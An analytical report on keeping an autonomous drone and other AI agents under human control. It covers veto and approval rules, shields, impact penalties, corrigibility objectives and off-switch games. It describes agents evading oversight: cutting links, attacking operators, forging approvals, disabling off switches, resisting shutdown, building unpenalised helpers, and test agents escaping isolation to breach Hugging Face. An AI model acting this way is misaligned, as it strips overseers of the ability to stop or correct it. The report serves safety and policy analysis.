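Suppose the drone's shield must ensure that no missile ever hits the operator. If a missile takes 10 seconds to land, its blast reaches 50 metres, and the operator's vehicle can travel at 20 metres per second, the shield has to block every shot aimed within 250 metres of the operator's present position. If the communication tower stands a kilometre away, a minimally interfering shield must let the drone destroy it, since that shot cannot hurt the operator. The drone earns its 9 points, just as it did under a perfectly enforced budget of zero. Shielding therefore enforces a ban much more firmly without extending it to other acts, such as destroying the tower.

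The guarantee also fails if the abstraction is wrong. If the operator boards a helicopter that flies at 60 metres per second, a permitted shot can hit it. When events contradict the abstraction, Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. In the tank example, such events lead to a "paradise state" from which the agent cannot lose, so the shield no longer has to block anything. A designer who wants to preserve human control would do better to treat a contradiction as a reason to stop.

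Sometimes nobody can write the abstraction in advance because the system's inner workings are unknown. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) uses the same kind of game for these systems, with a model inferred from experience. Such a model is least reliable about events that have rarely happened, and attacks on operators should be very rare. An agent in training may also seek out the model's errors, as the Road Runner agent did with its learned Blocker.

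Missing observations are easier to handle, but the shield must block more shots. If the shield learns the operator's position through the tower and the drone destroys the tower, the operator could be up to 6 kilometres away in any direction five minutes later. To allow for this, the shield must block every shot within about 6.25 kilometres of the last known position. Cutting the link therefore removes much of the drone's freedom to fire. A designer can get this effect more directly by changing what the drone may do when it receives nothing.

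### Two meanings of silence

The condition can refer to the operator's orders instead of the operator's safety. For a target $i$, two versions are

$$\text{Veto rule: } G(\text{veto}_i\rightarrow G\,\neg\text{strike}_i),\qquad \text{Approval rule: } G(\text{strike}_i\rightarrow\text{approved}_i).$$

Under the veto rule, the drone may not strike a target once a veto for it has arrived. Under the approval rule, it may strike only after an approval has arrived. A shield can enforce either rule. If the link is dead, neither message arrives, so the drone can strike all ten targets without breaking the veto rule, but it can't strike any under the approval rule.

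With the returns used earlier, and an operator who wants six of the ten strikes, the rules compare as follows.

| What the drone does | Return under the veto rule | Return under the approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 6 | 6 |
| Attacks the operator first | 9.5 | 0 |
| Destroys the tower first | 9 | 0 |
| Flies out of radio range | 8.5 | 0 |
| Fires before an answer can arrive | 8 | 0 |

One rule removes the gain from all four routes. It would also remove the gain from any other route that works by keeping the operator's answer from arriving, such as jamming the radio, so the designer does not have to foresee each one.

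The approval rule also needs very little modelling. The tank's shield has to plan ahead because water keeps flowing, but a drone can always hold its fire. A weapon lock that opens only for a valid approval is therefore enough, and it doesn't need to model towers or hills.

The drone now also has an incentive to stay in radio range and leave the tower standing, because all six of its points depend on approvals. Q-learning's indifference to interruption does not give an agent this incentive.

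Veto rules can fail even when the machine does nothing to prevent a veto. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, describes an accident at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Like an escalator, a drone under a veto rule keeps going until somebody objects, so it is as free to act when its operator is asleep or busy as when the operator is dead. Under the approval rule, the drone loses the chance to make some strikes when its operator is distracted.

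### What the drone could still gain

An approval rule removes the incentive to silence the operator but creates one to obtain approvals improperly. If the drone supplies the pictures the operator relies on, it could make the four unwanted targets look like permitted ones. If this carries no penalty and always works, the drone earns 10 points, more than any attack earned under the veto rule. A digital signature, like the one in the shutdown tests, would prevent forged approvals as long as the drone cannot access the key, but it would not stop the operator from approving a target because of a false picture. To prevent that, the operator needs a source of information the drone cannot alter, such as a second aircraft.

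The drone might also repeat a refused request. Suppose the operator wrongly approves 5 per cent of requests to strike an unwanted target, and these mistakes are independent. A drone that makes twenty requests then has a 64 per cent chance of getting approval at least once ($1-0.95^{20}$). Making each refusal final prevents this only if the drone cannot present the same target as a new one.

The drone also has an incentive to influence which operator it is assigned. If one operator would approve nine strikes and another only five, the drone gains 4 points by getting the first. It might do this without touching equipment or sending a false message, for example by behaving awkwardly whenever the stricter operator is on duty.

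Approvals that never expire bring back the original problem. Suppose the operator approves all ten targets before take-off and later learns that civilians have moved close to four of them. Withdrawing those approvals amounts to a veto, so the drone can again gain by cutting the link before the withdrawal arrives. If each approval lapses after a minute, the drone can gain only from strikes it completes within that minute.

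### The price of stopping on silence

Links also fail by accident. Let $q$ be the share of missions on which the link is dead from the start, through weather or enemy jamming. The average returns are then

$$\text{veto: } 6(1-q)+10q = 6+4q,\qquad \text{approval: } 6(1-q).$$

With $q=0.05$, the agent earns 6.2 points under the veto rule and 5.7 under the approval rule. With $q=0.5$, it earns 8 and 3, respectively. The extra points under the veto rule come partly from strikes the operator did not want, which average two per mission when $q=0.5$.

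On a mission with a dead link, the veto rule results in six wanted strikes and four unwanted ones, while the approval rule results in none. If the link fails only by accident, the approval rule is better when an unwanted strike does more than one and a half times as much harm as a wanted strike does good. That condition is easy to meet if the unwanted strikes would kill civilians, but it may not be if they would only waste ammunition. If the drone can cut the link itself, the veto rule gives it a reason to do so on every mission.

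An enemy can also exploit the approval rule, since jamming the radio disarms the drone. The defence commentary site War on the Rocks calls autonomous weapons increasingly critical because the US military is preparing to fight without reliable communications in a possible Indo-Pacific war. In such a war, approval for each strike would be hardest to get where commanders most wanted the weapons. Commanders could approve specific targets before the drone enters the jammed area, but they could not withdraw those approvals once it was inside.

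Requiring approval also delays the mission. An operator who takes 20 seconds to decide on each of ten targets adds more than three minutes, and a mobile launcher may have left by then. A ship under missile attack may have no time for approval.

### Lost links and US weapons policy

Holding fire is a safe default for a weapon, but an aircraft cannot simply stop in the air. Uncrewed aircraft therefore commonly have a lost-link procedure programmed before the flight, such as circling until the signal returns, flying to a set point, or landing. This procedure controls only where the aircraft goes, so the weapon needs its own default. Otherwise, a drone could circle as instructed and still fire at whatever it saw.

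The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), whose definitions resemble the two rules. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which is a form of approval. The category includes "fire and forget" munitions, which home in on their targets after launch without further guidance, so an operator who changes their mind may be unable to call one back. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but the operator can intervene and end an engagement, which is a form of veto. The directive exempts some supervised weapons from its special senior review, including those that defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one at a time. The exemption accommodates vetoes where approvals would take too long, but it covers only targets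 that are objects, not people.

The 2012 version of the directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version has no such clause. It mentions "communications degradation" only in its definition of failure, in a list that also includes jamming, software errors and human error. It requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging targets.

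The missing clause may matter less than it seems. A weapon that chose its own targets when the link failed would no longer count as semi-autonomous, so unless an exemption applied, it would need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive also requires a weapon to finish each engagement within a time and area that match its commander's intentions and, if it cannot, to stop or ask the operator. Leaving those limits triggers this safe default but losing the link does not, so a drone that lost its link one minute into a permitted thirty could carry on for the other twenty-nine.

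The directive also does not directly address a weapon that cuts its own communications link. It requires protection against tampering, and testers must check that weapons resist interference by "unauthorized parties", which more naturally describes an enemy than the weapon's own software. The requirement that testers analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour is closer to addressing the problem. A tester could meet it by rewarding the drone in a simulator for unapproved strikes and watching whether it learned to fly out of range.

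These provisions may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Peter Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks of a rapid revision if it shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

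In June 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision and include ways to intervene or end an engagement (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The weapons would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and records of how they selected their targets. But manual control of a drone needs a working link, so a drone could have all these features and still treat silence from its operator as permission. The bill would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which might reveal whether drones lost contact unusually often just before vetoes.

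### Keeping the stop outside the agent's reach

A shield or a weapon lock works only while the agent cannot alter it. Operators can cut a model's power, network access or credentials without its cooperation, but a capable agent may still find a way around a barrier its designers thought was secure.

Perez recounts a July 2026 case in which OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, using about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, set up a message board and broke out to the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand the program that scored them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI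 traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI's isolation was a form of outside enforcement, and it failed. The defence that worked was Hugging Face's, which did not depend on OpenAI's controls.

Perez argues that a society needs more than a stop button to stop a machine. Somebody must have the authority to use it, and the law must specify what evidence justifies a stop and whose knowledge counts. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems in a safe state, but Perez finds that such rules rarely define a safe state or set out what to do if the system evades the stop. Of 40 legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, only seven contained binding requirements on stopping.

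Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI to see what was missing in practice. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, informational and economic harms mostly lacked the legal authority for it, while physical harms and those involving AI agents mostly lacked the technical means. The 80 per cent is not a general failure rate, because a system that somebody stops in time may never cause a reportable incident. But the difference between the two groups suggests that a legal right to stop a drone would achieve little without a working mechanism for stopping it.

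Perez proposes a legal duty to keep an agentic system stoppable at every site where somebody could halt it, and emergency authority to order infrastructure operators to stop it. For the drone, those sites might include the weapon lock, the radio link, the ground station and any satellite that relays its orders. Several independent stops make circumvention harder, since defeating one leaves the others working. Perez also wants safeguards for when the stop itself fails. Limited fuel is one such safeguard for a drone, provided that only a ground crew can refuel it, because the drone can't keep flying indefinitely without them.

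## Can a constraint protect the operator's control itself instead of listing forbidden acts?

Besides locking the weapon, a designer could change the objective so that the drone scores worse whenever the operator loses control for any reason. The designer would then not have to list in advance every way the operator could lose control, and that list could be long. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2025) notes that an agent might disable its off switch, make promises or threats, copy itself to new servers or block access to its power source, among many other things.

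### Penalising changes in what the agent could achieve

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue goals other than its own. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start with a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$, which a program can generate at random. Let $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ be the best return the agent could still earn on $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

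$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)},$$

where the designer fixes the weight $\lambda$. Random goals are useful here because very different goals depend on the same things. Breaking a factory machine gets in the way of every goal that involves the machine's products, so the penalty protects the machine although nobody wrote a rule about machines. In the gridworld tests, five random goals were enough to make an agent cautious.

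An agent that is switched off can't pursue any goal. So if doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the switch raises the agent's attainable return on almost every auxiliary goal. The formula takes the absolute value of each change, so it penalizes a gain as much as a loss of the same size.

The size of the penalty depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and that the agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Comparing disabling the switch now with waiting one step gives a penalty of only 1 before scaling, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. Turner and colleagues therefore had the agent compare "disable the switch, then wait" with "wait" over enough steps for the shutdown to happen. The penalty is then $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 with their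 discount factor of 0.996.

### Which versions left the off switch alone

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. In one, the agent can reach its goal only by disabling the off switch, so it should fail the task. In the others, it should avoid getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner, avoid bumping into a person, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back, and leave a moving pallet alone.

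| Version | How it measures change | Off switch | Other tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Acting against not acting at each step, looking nine steps ahead | Left alone | None |
| Inaction AUP | Against a world where the agent never acted | Left alone | Vase |
| Model-free AUP | One step ahead | Disabled | None |
| Starting-state AUP | Against the starting state | Disabled | Pallet |
| Decrease AUP | Counts losses only | Disabled | None |
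| Relative reachability | Counts lost access to states only | Disabled | Vase |
| Ordinary Q-learning | No penalty | Disabled | Crate, person |

When $\lambda$ was above 1, the model-free version left the switch alone but never reached its goal. The version that passed every test had a perfect model of its world, which no real drone has.

Relative reachability, the rival measure in the table, comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It asks how much harder it has become to reach each possible state $x$, compared with a baseline state $s'_t$ such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing:

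$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\big(\rho(s'_t;x)-\rho(s_t;x),\,0\big).$$

Here $\rho(s;x)$ is between 0 and 1 and is higher the sooner the agent can get from $s$ to $x$. An agent that avoids shutdown can reach more states than one that has been switched off, so this measure does not penalize avoiding shutdown.

Krakovna and colleagues also ran an off-switch test and found the same pattern whether the penalty measured reachability or reward. When the baseline was an agent that never acts, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, and agents penalized for any change left it alone. The penalty on gains therefore protects the switch under either measure. The two groups got different results when the baseline was the starting state. All of Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone, probably because disabling it was irreversible, while the agent that Turner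 and colleagues tested disabled it.

Krakovna and colleagues also note that their result does not hold in the off-switch gridworld of Leike and colleagues, where an interruption holds the agent in place instead of ending the episode. It may not hold for the drone either, because a veto is a mild interruption. A drone that obeys one can still fly, look around and pursue most random goals, so escaping vetoes may change its attainable utility much less than escaping shutdown would.

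The penalty also applies to the work the designer wants done. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, the weight must be high enough to stop the agent from breaking a vase but low enough to let it break eggs for an omelette. A permitted strike destroys its target as permanently as a missile would destroy the tower, so a weight that protects the tower may stop the drone from firing at all. It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means for an aircraft. A car that does nothing on a winding road crashes, so a penalty measured against doing nothing would ignore any damage that such a crash would have caused.

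Some of the practical obstacles are smaller than they look. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) went beyond toy gridworlds and needed only one random auxiliary goal. Their agent completed its task and avoided many side effects, with modest extra computation.

### A helper that escapes the penalty

AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve. Armstrong uses this to argue against AUP in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. In his gridworld, a robot wants to reach a blue button, and the penalty depends on how easily it could reach a red one. The robot can also assemble a second robot from parts. It builds the second robot without legs, programs it to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever serves the first robot's goal, and finally attaches the legs.

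Building the helper never changes how quickly the first robot could reach the red button, so it incurs no penalty. From then on the first robot does nothing, which has a penalty of zero under the step-by-step baseline, and the helper can act without limit.

A designer can make this harder by looking ahead with the same do-nothing policy that defines the baseline. The helper is then still restricted, but less than the first robot was. The first robot had to avoid being *able* to press the red button easily, whereas the helper only has to avoid pressing it. More generally, Armstrong argues that because the penalty depends on what the agent could do later, an agent can lower it by restricting its own later actions. The helper doesn't need a mind, so even a boulder rolling in the right direction would work.

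One proposed fix replaces the random goals with the agent's own goal, since an agent would seek power mostly to pursue that goal. The agent can get around this too by building a helper, if it times the construction so that building and pausing are always worth the same.

Armstrong concludes that a helper mostly neutralises AUP but not relative reachability. A helper lets an agent gain more power than the penalty is meant to allow, but doesn't let it lose more, and relative reachability penalises only lost options. The designer must therefore choose between AUP, whose penalty on gains in power protects the off switch but can be defeated by a helper, and relative reachability, which has no such penalty. The objection matters more for software agents that can start copies of themselves than for a drone that can't build or reprogram anything.

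### Inferring the constraint from demonstrations

A designer could let the agent infer what is forbidden by watching people who respect the operator's control, instead of defining that control. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with two bridges. The shorter route crosses the lower bridge, where a lion is waiting. The simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained in it takes the lower bridge. An expert gives up reward by taking the longer route, and the agent can infer from this that something about the lower bridge is forbidden.

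The designer supplies the reward, the simulator and the recorded demonstrations. The method then looks for the set $C$ of forbidden state-action pairs that best explains them, assuming that the expert follows a permitted path $\tau$ with probability

$$p(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}}{Z_C}.$$

$Z_C$ is the sum of $e^{\beta r}$ over all permitted paths, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the expert picks the most rewarding ones. Forbidding a path that no expert took makes $Z_C$ smaller and the demonstrations more probable. The effect is greatest for high-reward paths.

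This works well on the drone's four original circumventions. With $\beta=1$ and no constraint, the model gives an obedient mission a probability of 1.4 per cent, because each of them scores higher than obedience. Forbidding the attack on the operator raises this to 2.5 per cent, and forbidding all four raises it to 100 per cent. A few obedient missions would therefore be strong evidence for all four bans, even though nobody had named them.

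In practice, a neural network represents the constraint. Training alternates between finding a good policy under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint until that policy resembles the expert's. In a reward-hacking test similar to the Boat Race gridworld, the agent with the inferred constraint performed at the expert's level.

Anwar and colleagues also applied a constraint learned from a four-legged robot to the same robot with two disabled legs and to a simpler robot with a different reward. Agents trained under it again matched the expert. Two rival methods also produced no violations after the transfer, but their constraints were so restrictive that the agents earned less reward than agents that ignored the constraint.

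To avoid that kind of excess, the method selects the fewest prohibitions that explain the data. It can therefore miss a ban on a route that the experts never had reason to take. Shooting down the relay satellite returned 5 points, and obedience returned 6 in the missions with four vetoes. If the experts nearly always choose the best option, say with $\beta=5$, an obedient mission is 99.3 per cent as probable without a ban on that route as with one. A hundred such missions would be only about twice as probable with the ban as without it, and the preference for few prohibitions could easily outweigh that. If the ban were missed, an agent on a mission with six vetoes, where obedience returns 4, would be free to shoot down the satellite and would gain by doing so.

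The designer can respond by recording missions with many vetoes. Every way of circumventing the operator becomes more tempting as vetoes increase, so an expert who still obeys provides evidence that all of them are forbidden, including those the designer has not thought of. But the simulator has to contain each route. If it has no hills, the drone can't learn anything from demonstrations about hiding behind one. Anwar and colleagues also assume a world without chance events, and their constraints depend only on the present state and action. A rule against striking before a veto can arrive would need a state that records how long the operator has had to answer.

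### Giving the stop command strict priority

A large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty for disobeying a stop command. Lexicographic ordering removes this trade-off by ranking obedience first and reward second. The agent would compare two plans by reward only if they were equally obedient.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that the stop command needs this kind of priority. Ordinary expected-utility theory permits, and even requires, an agent to evade shutdown if doing so has the highest expected utility. Evasion is impermissible whatever the task is worth only if obeying is worth infinitely more than the task. Ordinary numbers can't express this because, unlike lexicographic utilities, they have the Archimedean property, which means that enough copies of any positive amount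 add up to more than any other amount.

Benavoli and colleagues add that the agent's top priority must depend on the command. An agent that always prefers to stay on will resist shutdown, and one that always prefers to be off will try to cause it. Thornley proved that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other. The top-ranked objective should therefore reward the agent for being on or off as instructed. Benavoli and colleagues concede that this objective, though simple, is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

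They also suggest that a language model should always rank the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, above users' requests. Current models don't reliably do this. In the experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

The designer doesn't need an infinite penalty for the drone. It can never earn more than 10 points on a mission, so when disobedience is certain, a penalty above 10 outweighs everything it could gain. The argument of Benavoli and colleagues applies when the task's value has no known upper limit.

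Infinite priority also creates a problem that a large penalty avoids. Under strict priority, the task can affect the choice only among plans that score exactly the same on the top objective, and real plans hardly ever do. If staying on the ground makes disobedience even one chance in a billion less likely than flying does, a strictly lexicographic drone will never take off, because no number of targets can compensate for that difference.

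### Separate objectives for deference, access and honesty

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) offers a construction that allows such ties. A corrigible agent lets people correct it. Following Soares and colleagues (2015), Nayebi requires the agent to shut down when asked, neither prevent nor cause its own shutdown, build only successors that also respect shutdown, and otherwise pursue its task.

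Nayebi proves that no single reward can meet all five requirements in every world with a shutdown action after which the agent earns nothing, an action that replaces the reward with a much higher constant, and catastrophes that earn reward. Nayebi instead proposes an agent with five objectives.

| Objective | Scores highest when the agent |
|---|---|
| Deference, $U_1$ | Waits for the human instead of acting alone or shutting itself off |
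| Switch access, $U_2$ | Leaves the predicted chance that the off switch works unchanged |
| Honesty, $U_3$ | Sends only true messages |
| Caution, $U_4$ | Changes little else, by a version of AUP based on the agent's beliefs |
| Task, $U_5$ | Does what it was built to do |

The agent maximises $\sum_i\alpha_iU_i$, with weights in decreasing order that also satisfy

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\alpha_5 .$$

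$B$ is the most the task can be worth, and $c_{\min}$ is a constant between −1 and 0 that concerns the caution objective. For example, if $B$ is 10 and $c_{\min}$ is −0.5, the weights 250, 130, 120, 100 and 1 meet all the conditions. Finite weights are sufficient because the task's value has a limit, although Nayebi calls the objective lexicographic.

The main theorem covers a single round in which the agent can act, wait for a human's decision, or shut itself off. Every optimal policy then waits whenever it can, leaves the off switch as likely to work as before, sends only true messages, minimizes its impact, and earns as much reward as it can within those limits. This holds even if the human is irrational. The game has no action that rewrites the rewards, so the theorem does not contradict the earlier impossibility result.

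For the drone, this amounts to writing the approval rule into the objective instead of using a weapon lock. The drone would have to ask before striking the tower as well as before striking a target. Under the approval rule alone, it could gain by sending false pictures. The honesty objective fills that gap if pictures count as messages, but a drone that chose true but misleading messages would still satisfy it.

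Nayebi extends the theorem to many rounds, in which every helper the agent starts inherits the same five objectives. This answers Armstrong's objection by assumption. But the extension requires each of three safety margins to exceed

$$2B_{\max}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},\qquad B_{\max}=\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5 .$$

One of those margins is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, while the conditions on the weights make $B_{\max}$ more than 4.5 times $\alpha_4$. The requirement can therefore hold only if $9\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is less than 1, which means a discount factor below 0.1. An agent with such a discount factor values a point two steps away at less than a hundredth of a point now. The bound on the probability of failure also contains the factor $(\gamma^{-T}-1)/(\gamma^{-1}-1)$ for $T$ rounds, which at such a discount factor is over a billion after ten rounds. The many-round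 theorem is therefore almost uninformative about an agent that plans ahead, though the single-round theorem does not have this problem.

The theorems also assume that "off" is a single state that one action can reach. Perez points out that many actors share control over AI agents, and that stopping a system at one point may leave it running elsewhere. A software agent could preserve access to the switch on one server and keep working on another.

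### When the protected objective is mismeasured

Giving an objective priority makes it count more but doesn't ensure that it measures the right thing. If the switch-access score only checks whether the communication tower is standing, the drone will protect the tower no matter how many points it loses, but it can still fly behind a hill, where the operator's signal may not reach it.

An error in the top objective can also do more harm than an error further down. If the top objective rewards a stronger radio signal without a cap, a strictly lexicographic drone would spend the whole mission looking for better reception.

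Nayebi does allow for errors. In the single-round game, the probability of acting without permission, lying or having an avoidable impact is at most

$$\Big(\frac1{\Delta_1}+\frac1{\Delta_2}+\frac1{\Delta_3}\Big)\big(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}+4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\big),$$

where the $\Delta$s are the safety margins, $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is how far the agent falls short of the best policy and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned objective in any situation. The weights above give margins of 140, 120 and 30. If the learned deference score is wrong by 0.01 somewhere, its weight of 250 turns this into an error of 2.5, and the bound on failure is already 49 per cent. Multiplying the four safety weights by a common factor never brings the bound below 33 per cent, because it enlarges the error along with the margins. A bound is not a forecast, and the real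 failure rate could be far lower. But training usually reduces average error, whereas this guarantee depends on the worst error anywhere.

Nayebi presents the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning one of collecting good data, and suggests measures that developers could use with current language models. For example, they could use the probability of a stop token as a proxy for deference, and factual accuracy, checked against retrieved documents, as a proxy for honesty. This description is fair, but constrained reinforcement learning with a learned cost also depends on collecting good data.

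Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these requirements. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, so a tester could certify the drone for the next thousand steps but not permanently.

### Uncertainty about what the operator wants

An agent might also defer because it thinks the operator knows something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what a human wants but may be wrong about what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

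Suppose the drone has found what looks like a missile launcher. It believes there is an 80 per cent chance that a strike is worth 1 to the operator, and a 20 per cent chance that civilians are nearby and the strike is worth −2. Striking at once has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the drone asks, and the operator knows the truth, the operator approves the good strike and stops the bad one, for an expected value of 0.8. In general, if $U$ is the unknown value of the action,

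$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0),$$

so asking a well-informed and rational operator is never worse than deciding alone. The drone would also want to keep the tower standing, since it needs the operator's answer. This is different from safe interruptibility, which makes an agent indifferent to being overruled.

However, it requires a different kind of drone from the one in Hamilton's story. That drone received a point for every target, so its objective was certain and a veto gave it no new information about that objective.

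The incentive to ask also shrinks as the drone becomes more confident. Let $p$ be its estimate of the chance that the strike is bad. Asking a perfect operator gains $2p$, which is 0.4 at 20 per cent but only 0.02 at 1 per cent, and a small cost of waiting would cancel that. If the operator gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, the gain from asking is

$$2p(1-e)-e(1-p).$$

If the operator is wrong 5 per cent of the time, this turns negative once $p$ falls below about 2.6 per cent. By its own estimate, the drone then does better to strike without asking, and it would have the same reason to ignore a veto.

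If the drone's estimate is right, little is lost, because it stops asking only when its own judgement is better than the operator's. A drone that is confident but wrong is dangerous. It may have learned from missions without civilians, or be unable to represent what the operator cares about. Turner and colleagues cite work by Carey showing that an earlier version of this approach depends on a correct description of the possible human objectives, which AUP does not need.

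Later work examines what happens when the human is not a perfect judge. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) model irrationality as a randomly chosen utility function. Benavoli and colleagues object that the irrational human in this model unrealistically tries to minimise utility. They prove that when the human's reasoning is merely limited, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the human wants. A network that produces a single best guess does not represent this uncertainty.

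They also point out that ordinary training data can weaken a robot's deference. Annotators usually have to choose one of two answers, even when they can't compare them. They may then choose differently on different days, which makes them look irrational, and a robot has less reason to defer to someone who seems irrational. Letting annotators say "I can't compare these" would avoid that false impression.

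Giving the operator more information does not always help either. Nayebi reports a result by Garber and colleagues (2025) that doing so, or giving the robot less information, can reduce the robot's incentive to wait, because the operator learns something from the waiting itself.

### An agent that stays wary of anything new

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose an agent that grows confident about familiar situations but not about new ones. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes that rewards as low as $-L$ are possible, for some large $L$. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore expects little gain from an unfamiliar plan and sees much to lose. Whenever the value it predicts for its best plan falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor, which may be a person or another program.

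If the agent assigns probability $q$ to getting the worst reward, $-L$, from now on, its predicted value is at most $1-(L+1)q$. With $L=999$, a probability of 0.2 per cent is enough to trigger the handover. For new events, this probability never quite reaches zero, because the agent considers every world that a computer could simulate. Some of those worlds behave exactly as experience suggests until a certain event first happens, and then give a reward of $-L$ forever.

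The safety guarantee concerns any event $E$ that a program can recognise from the record of actions, observations and rewards. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest such program. If

$$L\ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the agent's own optimising policy never causes $E$ before a mentor has done so. Nobody has to write the program or think of the event. One value of $L$ covers every event that is simple enough, so if no mentor has ever attacked the operator, shot at the tower or fired while the link was dead, the agent won't be the first to do so. This comes closer than the other approaches to covering routes that nobody has listed.

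However, the guarantee covers only events that can be identified from the record. If a veto never arrived, the record doesn't show that the operator would have vetoed the strike. It does show the aircraft flying behind a hill, but human pilots do that routinely, so it isn't new. The designer would need mentors who never fire when out of contact, and the agent would then have learned something like the approval rule from them.

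This kind of caution requires a lot of mentor involvement. Each additional bit in the description of $E$ doubles the $L$ that the guarantee needs, and the proven limit on safety handovers grows in proportion to $L$. The mentors also take over at random times to show the agent new strategies. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this happens less and less often and that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better. But with their schedule and a discount factor of 0.99, the mentors would still be in control about 70 per cent of the time after a million steps.

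The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it avoids harmless actions that no mentor has tried and may never achieve anything beyond the mentors' skill. No computer can run the agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave practical approximations to future work. They also acknowledge that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.
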